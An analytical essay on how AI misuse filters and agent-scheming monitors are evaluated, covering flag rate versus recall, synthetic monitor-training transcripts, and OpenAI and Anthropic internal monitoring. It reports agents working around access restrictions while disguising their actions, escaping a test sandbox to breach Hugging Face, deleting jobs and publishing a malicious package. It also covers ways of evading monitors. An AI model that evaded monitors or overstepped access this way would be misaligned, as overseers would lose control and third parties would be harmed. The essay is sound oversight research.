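Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its filters largely on synthetic text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with what they call a constitution, a written list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each subject, and the team translated and reworded these to get more examples. They also added harmless text from other sources.

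The constitution shapes both the examples and their labels, so testing the filter on more text from the same process would be circular. Anthropic ran two checks that do not depend on that process. It paid outsiders to try to defeat the filter, and it measured how often the filter refused real users' requests.

The first results came from different versions of the filter. The prototype held up against the outside testers but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it unusable. An improved version refused about 1.74%. Another, with a constitution limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes this increase as not statistically significant. Sharma and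 colleagues had set the thresholds on other data, including WildChat, rather than on this sample. However, the outside testers had not targeted either improved version.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the same filter against attacks and on real traffic. Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours attacking it. The team also ran it for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring live queries without affecting what users saw. The filter flagged 0.05% of those queries.

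Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The two figures are not comparable, because the 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded model, measured on a sample of conversations with a filter for chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged by a filter with a wider remit. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the earlier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop from that version is about a third. Two intermediate systems refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed more compute to run.

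The systems with refusal rates of 0.073% and 0.038% both had thresholds meant to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. A flag rate can therefore change by a factor of two or more even between two collections of real conversations, so a company has to measure it on its own traffic.

### What a flag rate shows about false alarms

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of queries refused, harmful or not. The two are close only if few of the flagged queries were harmful. Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The flag rate is then

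flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F.

When π is tiny, the first term is almost zero and the flag rate is close to F. The two never differ by more than π. This estimate requires only the assumption that harm is rare. It needs no labels and does not depend on the people or models that wrote the training data.

The flag rate is sure to be close to the false positive rate, F, if harmful queries are rare compared with flagged ones. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million queries. If 10 of the million are harmful, at most 10 flags can be correct, so F must lie between 0.049% and 0.050%. If 400 are harmful, as many as 400 flags could be correct, and F could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.05%. Over 99.9% of the traffic is harmless in both cases, but in the second the flag rate could be five times F. The flag rate is still a ceiling on F, as is the Gemini probe's 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts, because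 any real attack the probe flagged among them would count as a false alarm.

A low average can also hide a group of users whom the filter blocks constantly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately set the filters for Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026, to trigger on many requests that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the filters blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and a less capable model answered them instead. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reports that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. A biologist would have seen far more fallbacks than the average user, and so did some outside evaluators. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. The 95% figure counts sessions, which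 can contain many queries, so it cannot be compared with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier shadow deployment.

### Why a flag rate cannot show recall

Suppose that a million queries include 100 harmful ones, and that two filters each flag 500 queries:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries flagged | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless queries flagged | 410 | 490 |
| Flag rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
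| False positive rate | 0.041% | 0.049% |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |

Filters A and B have the same flag rate, and a filter that never flagged anything would have the best flag rate. Reviewers could tell A and B apart by reading the 500 queries each one flagged, which would show a precision of 18% for A and 2% for B. They would still not know A's recall. The 90 harmful queries among A's flags would give it a recall of 90% if the traffic contained 100 harmful queries, and 9% if it contained 1,000. To find out which, somebody would have to search the queries that A let through.

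Testing on constructed attacks gives a recall figure without that search, but the figure applies only to those attacks. The Gemini probe caught 91% of the short attacks that experts chose and 58% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded. Its recall on real misuse could be close to either figure, or lower than both, depending on how attackers phrase their requests.

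## Agent monitors tuned on generated transcripts

Chatbots receive harmful requests every day, but there are few recorded cases of agents scheming (secretly working towards a goal that conflicts with the assigned task). *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore tuned monitors on synthetic transcripts alone, then tested them on transcripts of agents that ran real code. Much of the improvement from tuning carried over to the test, and this result is some of the strongest evidence that synthetic data can work.

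Each monitor is a language model with a prompt. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and their results, but not the agent's written reasoning. It then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. In most of the experiments, tuning meant changing the prompt.

### Two ways to generate transcripts

Like Anthropic's filters, both training sets start from a written definition of the harm. Under that definition, an agent must both pursue a conflicting goal and hide this from the people overseeing it.

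For the first set, STRIDE, the team listed 77 settings, 376 user tasks and 73 kinds of misbehaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each transcript in a single response, including the computer's replies. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated how likely the transcript was to have come from a real test computer. If the rating was below 7 out of 10, Gemini rewrote the transcript using Claude's criticism, and most transcripts passed within three or four rounds. At first, Claude criticised the misbehaviour as unrealistic, and the rewrites removed it from transcripts meant to contain scheming. The team fixed this by telling both models to leave the misbehaviour alone.

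For the second set, Gloom, one instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent and another simulated the computer, inventing a result for each tool call. The agent was told either to pursue a hidden goal or to behave honestly. The design also allows for honest agents that make mistakes, so that a monitor has to tell accidents from scheming.

In both sets, the label comes from the instructions, and a language model then checks that the transcript matches them. Storf and colleagues noticed that this check could be circular, because a filter that looks for scheming in the same way as the monitor would discard the cases that fool both. They therefore told the filter what misbehaviour to expect and asked only whether it was there. This is easier than detection, but the filter could still discard misbehaviour too subtle for it to confirm.

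The invented computer in a generated transcript may also introduce errors. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of synthetic websites for training agents, found that only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed in generated environments that hadn't been checked. A single check by a language model still missed many of the defects.

### A test scored by running code

The test transcripts came from ControlArena, an open-source collection of environments in which agents work on real, isolated computers. The team used five environments, with tasks such as editing cloud configurations, managing email and transferring money. In the scheming runs, the agent also received a secret side task, such as adding a backdoor account. The team removed this instruction before the monitor read the transcript.

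| | STRIDE | Gloom | ControlArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tuning | Tuning | Testing |
| Transcripts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Tool results | Invented | Invented | Real |
| Check on the scheming label | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A program |

The program checks whether the side task succeeded, for example by running a function that the agent was supposed to sabotage. This improved on the labels in *Building Black Box Scheming Monitors*, an earlier report by some of the same researchers. A language model had helped correct those labels, and a reader objected that the test might be "somewhat circular" because monitors would tend to agree with that model. The researchers replied that labels based only on the agent's instructions would make a monitor look worse than it was, while relabelling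 raised its score and could eventually make it look better than it was. They had also been willing to change a label when the output of a monitor in training gave convincing reasons against it, but in practice they dropped such transcripts, which can also inflate a score.

### Where further tuning stopped helping

Storf and colleagues report a partial AUROC, which counts only thresholds with a false positive rate below 20%. Judging by the published values, it is the monitor's average recall over that range, so random guessing would score about 0.10 and a perfect monitor 1.

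The researchers first tried 15 prompts, 12 written by language models and 3 by themselves, with each of three monitor models. The combination of prompt and model that did best on Gloom scored 0.853 on the ControlArena test, and the one that did best on STRIDE scored 0.866. A one-sentence prompt that only asked for a suspicion score reached 0.735.

A longer prompt might have produced some of that gain without the synthetic data, so a fairer comparison is between the prompt selected using the synthetic data and a typical prompt from the same pool. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the best prompt on STRIDE also beat the median prompt on the test. The best prompt on Gloom did slightly worse than the median, though the difference was within the margin of error. Gloom therefore helped rule out bad prompts, but there is little evidence that it could pick the best of the good ones.

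The team then tried heavier tuning. In the human version, researchers studied the monitor's mistakes, borrowed reasoning from monitors that had avoided them, and wrote five variants of the prompt. They kept the variant that did best on validation data and repeated the process for up to three rounds. In the automated version, two programs rewrote the prompt or added examples to it.

Both methods helped when they started from the one-sentence prompt. Human refinement on Gloom raised its test score to 0.895, the highest in the main experiments. Storf and colleagues recommend this prompt partly because of that score, so the score is probably a little too high, as the best of many results usually is.

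Tuning the winner of the sweep usually did not raise its test score, and sometimes lowered it. Human refinement on Gloom, for example, raised the training score but not the test score. Only human refinement on STRIDE produced a statistically significant improvement on the test. In a forum summary of the paper, the team concludes that the synthetic data can identify good prompts but cannot support finer tuning.

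One reason is that a new instruction affects every verdict. A monitor told to be more suspicious of deleted files may catch a case it had missed but also raise false alarms on routine clean-ups. Heavier tuning also seems to have fitted the prompts to peculiarities of the generated data. One automatically written prompt gives special advice on content moderation and recruitment, neither of which is among the five test environments.

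Storf and colleagues suggest that either the data or prompting itself could be limiting performance. In a pilot study, they fine-tuned another model, Kimi K2.6, on the 2,000 synthetic transcripts. It scored 0.907 on the test, no better than the same model with a good prompt. This suggests that the data is the limit, but the evidence is weak because the team tried only simple training methods. With more aggressive training, the model fitted the training data much more closely but did worse on held-out synthetic transcripts. About 87% of its scores were 1 or 10, the only two values in its training labels, so it could no longer rank transcripts finely.

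The pilot also shows where tuning helped:

| Environment (partial AUROC, Kimi K2.6) | Untuned | Best prompt from the sweep | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.943 |
| AgentDojo | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| SHADE Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.826 |
| RogueEval | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.737 |

Tuning made little difference on the first two environments, where the untuned monitor was already good. The gains came from the other three. The SHADE Arena figures are probably too high, because the pilot left out the longest 45% of its transcripts, which are likely to be harder.

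Even a high partial AUROC doesn't show that a monitor is ready for use, because when scheming is rare, a false positive rate of a few per cent is enough to make most flags false alarms. In the earlier report, the researchers aimed for good recall at false positive rates as low as 0.1%. Average recall over rates up to 20% is weak evidence of recall at rates that low.

### How independent the test is

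The test labels do not depend on a language model's judgment. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated STRIDE and served as one of the test agents and one of the monitors, but it did not determine whether a side task had succeeded. If tuning had only taught the monitors to match the judgments of the models that generated the training data, their scores on this test would not have improved much.

Storf and colleagues checked by hand that every side task in the test set fitted the definition of scheming behind the synthetic training data. This was a sensible way to test the same concept in a new setting, but the training and test sets both lack any kind of scheming that the definition leaves out.

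The agents also misbehaved because someone told them to. A program can confirm that an agent added a backdoor, but the claim that the agent meant to deceive anyone still depends on the instruction. The same problem arises with deception detectors. An agent that developed its own goal might misbehave at different times and in different ways, so a monitor's recall on instructed agents may not apply to it. Storf and colleagues call the test "semi-realistic" for this reason.

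They also excluded every run in which the agent received a side task but did not complete it, about 49% of those runs. If they kept every success, they discarded roughly 3,600 runs to obtain 3,750 scheming transcripts. They did this because they could not reliably tell a failed attempt from a run in which the agent ignored the side task. But in the earlier project, the vast majority of agents with such instructions attempted sabotage. If the same was true here, many of the discarded runs were failed attempts that a monitor should flag. Excluding them could bias recall in either direction, because some failed attempts are clumsy and obvious while others stop before leaving much evidence.

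The honest half of the test may be too easy to classify. Its transcripts come from agents that had a clear task and no side task, whereas real users change their minds, give odd instructions and ask for things that look suspicious out of context. A monitor that flags anything unrelated to the task could do well on ControlArena and still raise many false alarms in a company's traffic.

### Measuring resemblance with SynAE

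A developer with some real transcripts can at least check whether the synthetic ones resemble them. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, offer a set of measures for this. They designed it for data that tests how well agents use tools, but many of the measures could also be applied to a monitor's test set. The measures cover three properties:

- Validity is the share of examples in which the agent's tool calls or final answer accomplish what the user asked. A language model decides this unless the developer supplies fixed rules.
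- Fidelity is similarity to the real data. Some measures compare how often agents use each tool, or which tool they use next. Others represent each text as a list of numbers and measure what share of the synthetic texts lie close to a real one (called precision) and what share of the real texts lie close to a synthetic one (called recall). These have nothing to do with a monitor's precision and recall.
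- Diversity is the variety within the synthetic data. One measure, the Vendi score, depends on how different the examples are from one another. Another is the entropy of categories that the developer chooses.

Suppose that 50% of the tool calls in a company's real transcripts search for files, 30% send emails and 20% delete files. In its synthetic transcripts, the shares are 60%, 40% and 0%. SynAE compares tool use by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

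½ (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.20.

The measure ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no tool in common. If each request needs exactly one tool call, the company can also treat the three kinds of request as categories and calculate their entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 1.03 for the real data and 0.67 for the synthetic data, out of a possible 1.10. The company can see from either measure that something is missing from the synthetic data, and from the individual shares that it is deletion, which matters a great deal for an agent monitor.

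If someone swapped every label, so that harmful transcripts counted as harmless and harmless ones as harmful, the distance would still be 0.20 and the entropy 0.67, because neither calculation uses the labels.

### What SynAE detects and misses

Wang and colleagues tested the measures by damaging data in known ways, using three published benchmarks in place of real data. When they replaced a growing share of tool calls and answers with wrong ones, measured validity fell almost one for one. When they filled a dataset of conversations about tourist attractions with copies of a single conversation, 99% of the synthetic answers were still close to a real one, but only 0.4% of the real answers were close to a synthetic one.

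A second experiment showed that a single measure can mislead. The team masked 90% of the words in the tourist conversations and had a language model fill the gaps. The Vendi score for the instructions rose from 9.8 to 25.0, which looks like an improvement, but the entropy of cities and attraction types fell from 4.26 to 2.55. SynAE's ranking measure, which checks whether three test agents rank in the same order on both datasets, was still perfect, which is possible because a weak agent can remain weaker than a strong one even on badly distorted data.

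The validity measure depends on the accuracy of the language model that acts as judge. On 100 synthetic tourist conversations, Cohen's kappa between the model's verdicts and human ones was 0.61, so many of its verdicts could have been wrong. On ACP, a benchmark of planning puzzles, the model accepted only 63% of the answers even when the team had masked nothing, so either the answers or the judge must often have been wrong.

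ACP also shows that synthetic answers can resemble real ones without being correct. Its answers are all yes or no, so a wrong "yes" looks the same as a right one. In one damaged version, where copies of a single question made up 90% of the data, at least 96% of the synthetic answers were close to a real answer, and vice versa, but the judge accepted only 32% of the synthetic answers.

A monitor's label is also a yes or no, and SynAE does not measure whether it is correct. Even perfect validity would not show that the label is correct, because an agent can finish the user's task and install a backdoor along the way. Such a transcript could pass the validity check whether it was labeled "scheming" or "honest".

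Training data also doesn't have to look much like the test data to be useful. STRIDE includes settings as remote as building self-replicating space probes, and its typical transcript has about 4,500 tokens, compared with 21,800 in Gloom. The STRIDE prompt sweep still transferred at least as well as the Gloom one. Resemblance matters more for a test set, because the developer wants the error rates measured on it to apply to real traffic.

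Measuring how closely synthetic transcripts resemble real ones requires real transcripts. STRIDE relied on Claude to judge whether transcripts looked realistic, so rewriting them would not have corrected any misconception about real transcripts that Claude and Gemini shared. A company can compare synthetic honest transcripts with its own traffic, but it has few or no real scheming transcripts to compare with synthetic ones, which is one reason companies test agent monitors on synthetic attacks. People also need to label a sample of the real traffic, because a synthetic set can match that traffic in every measured respect and still have the wrong labels.

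## How OpenAI and Anthropic test the monitors on their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents for much of their own programming and research, and both run monitors over the transcripts. They have plenty of real traffic, which academic researchers usually lack, but it contains very few confirmed cases of serious misbehaviour, so they have had to find test cases elsewhere. OpenAI has pointed to incidents that its employees reported, and Anthropic has used constructed attacks. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These break-ins gave them some real cases to test on.

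### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole record of a session, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it looks for actions that conflict with the user's intent or company rules, and gives each suspicious case a category and severity. People then review those cases. Less than 0.1% of traffic is not covered, mainly in custom or local set-ups.

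Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several workarounds, including disguising what it was doing, before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and changed them, which made such cases rarer. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

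A thousand alerts in at least 20 million runs is at most one in 20,000, so false alarms at this severity must be rare. But as with the misuse filters, a low flag rate is not evidence of high recall. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, and how reassuring that is depends on how often it would catch scheming. A monitor with a 90% chance of catching each case would miss three out of three only once in 1,000 times, while one with a 5% chance would miss 20 out of 20 more than a third of the time.

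OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. It reported a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but noted that this test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects. The staff's deliberate attacks could also yield a recall figure if OpenAI divided the number the monitor caught by the number attempted, but Tarre gives only the alerts.

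### Employee reports as a test set

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through internal channels, and had found others that might have gone unnoticed. These reports have an advantage over synthetic data because they come from actual use and the monitor did not produce them. But an incident obvious enough for an employee to notice is probably easy for the monitor to catch too.

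Suppose that 100 incidents occur and half are obvious:

| | Incidents | Reported by employees | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Subtle | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 60 |

Recall measured against the employees' reports is 50/50, or 100%, but true recall is 60%. The reports are incomplete, since OpenAI says the monitor found incidents that nobody had reported.

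The number of reports matters as well, and Tarre does not give it. If there were only five, a monitor with 55% recall on that kind of incident would catch all five about one time in 20.

In an online discussion, a reader called employee reports a low bar and asked an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the monitor how the company tested it against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and that in the near term the monitor should catch it planning one, because current models seem to have little control over what they write in their reasoning. The researcher added that attacking the monitor, and training models to disguise their reasoning, had become a high priority.

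That reply is a plausible reason to expect high recall, but it is not a measurement. It also assumes that a model will write something incriminating before it does something harmful.

Another reader worried that a scheming model might refuse to report a copy of itself. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to measure this, and said several monitors, including older models, check each run. Using several monitors helps against collusion between copies, but not against a mistake that all the models share.

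### Anthropic's constructed attacks

Anthropic has published much more about recall. Its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors built on Claude Opus 4.6. The first reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and covers all such output from the most common agent programs. The second also reads the prompt, which contains the earlier part of the session. It covers everything the first monitor flags, 25% of the exchanges in which one of those common programs takes an action, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. Agents take many actions and each new prompt includes the earlier ones, so the 25% sample can also show the monitor actions from exchanges that were not sampled.

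Anthropic tested two versions of the prompt-reading monitor, one that gives its verdict at once and a later one that reasons first. These are some of the shares they flagged:

| Test material | Source | Verdict at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or scheming behaviour | Synthetic | 92% | 100% |
| Secret side tasks in SHADE-Arena, agent's reasoning off | Benchmark | 89% | 94% |
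| Secret side tasks in SHADE-Arena, agent's reasoning on | Benchmark | 94% | 97% |
| MonitorBench Hard | Benchmark | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | Benchmark, lengthened | 68% | 63% |
| Attacks from an internal exercise | Written by people | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium-effort attack strategies | METR staff member | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Best attack strategy | METR staff member | about 0% | about 0% |
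| Reckless or insecure actions | Recorded internal use | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| All monitored traffic | Recorded internal use | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version caught every synthetic transcript but only five of the seven real ones. Seven transcripts are too few to establish a gap, because 5 out of 7 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%. It is also unclear whether the seven are a fair sample. Anthropic writes that people or systems outside the monitoring pipeline "often" identified transcripts of this kind, so the pipeline itself may have found some of the seven, and those would be easy for the monitor to catch.

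The most informative rows come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of its staff spent three weeks looking for ways past the monitors and found a strategy that almost always worked, so recall depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find and exploit the worst weaknesses unaided, partly because the model did not name them when asked to guess. Anthropic also withholds the details from the public document so that future models do not learn them in training. It acknowledges that its protection relies significantly on this secrecy, and that the monitor would do worse against a model that had the relevant information.

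The results overstate how much the later version improved. The METR tester had refined the attacks mostly against the earlier version, so they were less effective against the later one. The later version also flagged about three times the share of internal traffic that the earlier one did. Changes in the traffic may explain part of that rise, but a monitor can raise its recall simply by flagging more.

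Long transcripts remained a problem for both versions. When 200,000 tokens of harmless text came before the attack, the later version's recall on MonitorBench Hard fell from 87% to 63%. With another 200,000 tokens after the attack, it fell to 32%. Anthropic considers this second test less realistic because in practice the monitor runs many times during a long session.

The output-only monitor caught 96% of SHADE-Arena runs that testers had selected for stealth, but only 72% of single passages of synthetic reasoning. Anthropic produced those passages by telling a model without the usual refusal training to play a misaligned character. In some of the passages the monitor missed, the model considered a harmful action and then decided against it. Anthropic labels these as passages the monitor should catch, although they could be labeled harmless because the model didn't take the action. This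 choice lowers the reported figure.

### Recall through a pipeline

A flag has no effect until it reaches somebody who can act on it. At Anthropic, a second automated stage discards 95% of the prompt-reading monitor's flags and summarises the most worrying of the rest. Researchers then read roughly 50 transcripts a week. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a critique from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objects that the published figures mostly describe the first filter, although later filters can discard what it caught.

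Suppose that the monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts, the second stage passes on 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they receive. Out of 100 harmful transcripts, 90 get a flag, 63 reach a person and about 50 lead to action:

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.504.

A company that published only the first figure would report 90% recall for a system that acts on half of all harm. If the monitor read only half the traffic, the system would act on 25% of all harm.

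Multiplying the rates works only if each stage's rate is measured on the harmful transcripts that the previous stage passed on. If testers ran every stage separately on the same 100 attacks and got 90%, 70% and 80%, the rate for the whole pipeline could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It would be 70% if the second stage also missed every attack that the other two missed, and 40% if no two stages missed the same attack. The simplest solution is to put attacks in at the start and count how many come out at the end.

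Anthropic's April update includes one small test of this kind. The company planted the five transcripts from its internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. Anthropic did not run a similar test for flags from the output-only monitor. It also changes the second-stage filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, and has not tested the whole pipeline on transcripts designed to evade it.

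Later stages of monitoring have also missed real cases. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not surface them, probably because it concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. A table of first-stage recall would count both as successes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar failure in a different monitoring system, where human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer.

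Low recall on each attack may matter less if a misaligned model attacks repeatedly. Anthropic thinks a model that attacks at all will probably attack more than once. If recall is 50% and the model makes three attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But this calculation assumes the misses are independent. If the model uses the METR tester's best strategy three times, the monitor will probably miss every attempt.

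GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Its fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble the attacks a misaligned model might make. The second and third figures depend on this, because a pipeline could surface and escalate every synthetic attack and still miss real ones. This recommendation is also the hardest to follow, because nobody has a collection of real sabotage attempts to compare the synthetic ones with.

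Coverage by type of deployment is much easier to report, and an incident at Anthropic shows why it matters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the Anthropic document of the same name, describes an employee whose AI use was not covered by the automated monitoring. That employee's agent started sub-agents that were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Staff noticed only because of the damage, and no recall figure for the monitor would include the incident. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

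### What monitors flagged before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier alerts, all from conventional security and system monitoring.

On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until a further alert on 19 July,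 by which time Hugging Face had already made the breach public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Judged on this incident alone, the security tools did well at the first stage, raising an alert two weeks before the breach, but the pipeline as a whole failed because no one stopped the agents in time.

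The breach is weak evidence of the recall of the monitor that OpenAI described in March. OpenAI writes that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding, not on research workloads such as this test. The figure of more than 99.9% coverage applied only to coding traffic, so it could be accurate even if most of the agents' reasoning elsewhere in the company went unmonitored.

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation. It states that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI revised the system after the incident, so this is not a test on an unseen case. In preliminary experiments, the model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is better evidence in one respect, because OpenAI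 already used the reviewer in production. The report gives no recall or false positive rate for either system.

### Anthropic's incidents replayed through its monitors

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests ran without the monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to its later assessment, Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The search had left out a batch of transcripts with internet access, and a fourth incident turned up there in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. The review found the same four incidents and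 no others as serious.

Anthropic ran the first three through several of its monitors. The offline monitor here is the prompt-reading type, now built on Claude Opus 4.8 with a second-stage filter. It is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions like these. The auto-mode classifier checks an agent's actions before they run.

| Share of actions flagged or blocked | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
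|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | about 1% | about 50% | flagged, no rate given |
| Offline monitor, agent's reasoning removed | about 50% | not given | none |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |

Anthropic concludes that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the other two. It would have caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. Three incidents are too few to estimate recall. The monitor also might not have read the relevant actions, because it sampled only 0.2% of the traffic in which the cyber incidents occurred, according to the commentary on Anthropic's August report. At that rate, it would read about two actions in a run of 1,000. If it flagged 1% of the actions it read, the chance of any flag during the run would be about 2%.

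In the most serious of the three cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. Removing the reasoning raised the flag rate from about 1% to about 50%. In the SHADE-Arena tests, by contrast, the monitor had done slightly better when the agent reasoned in writing.

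This also weakens the OpenAI researcher's argument that models will reveal their misbehavior in their reasoning. Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to conceal its actions. The plan was visible, but the monitor accepted the excuse that came with it.

Like the monitor, Anthropic's staff at first gave weight to the models' apparent belief that their targets were part of a simulation. In July, they described the incidents as closer to operational failures for that reason. After further experiments, they concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. If they had used their July interpretation to label the Mythos 5 transcript for misalignment, the label could have repeated the monitor's mistake even though the transcript was real, and the monitor's failure to flag it might have been scored as correct.

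Two of the better results are weak evidence of a monitor's quality. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch these behaviours, but it built them in response to the incidents. Its filters for cyber misuse would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would presumably have stopped a well-behaved model too. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the filters still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the model reached the internet.

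Anthropic has also built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 scenario, which can supply many more runs than one real incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs. But whenever it dismissed the environment as simulated in its reasoning, it was right. A monitor that accepts the same claim would be right about the simulation but wrong about the real incident, even if the two transcripts were nearly identical. Editing the real transcript avoids this problem. Anthropic removed only the reasoning and kept the real actions and their known consequences, so it could see what had misled the monitor.

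## A hospital alarm and network intrusion detectors: what later independent tests found

AI companies mostly measure their own monitors, on traffic that nobody else can see. Outsiders have had more chance to check warning systems in medicine and network security. The Epic sepsis model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection. Intrusion detectors search network traffic for attacks, and the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored large tests of them in 1998 and 1999. In both cases, independent researchers later found reasons to distrust the first results.

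### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software. Version 1 is a regression formula that combines vital signs, laboratory results, medication, procedures and other details into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 20 minutes during a hospital stay. Epic fitted the formula to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

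Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at Michigan Medicine, which had not supplied any of Epic's data. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

They also examined alerts at a score of 6 or more, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggests. At that threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients, the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living reported. There were 2,552 cases of sepsis, so about 840 of some 6,900 alerts were correct, a precision of about 12%. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

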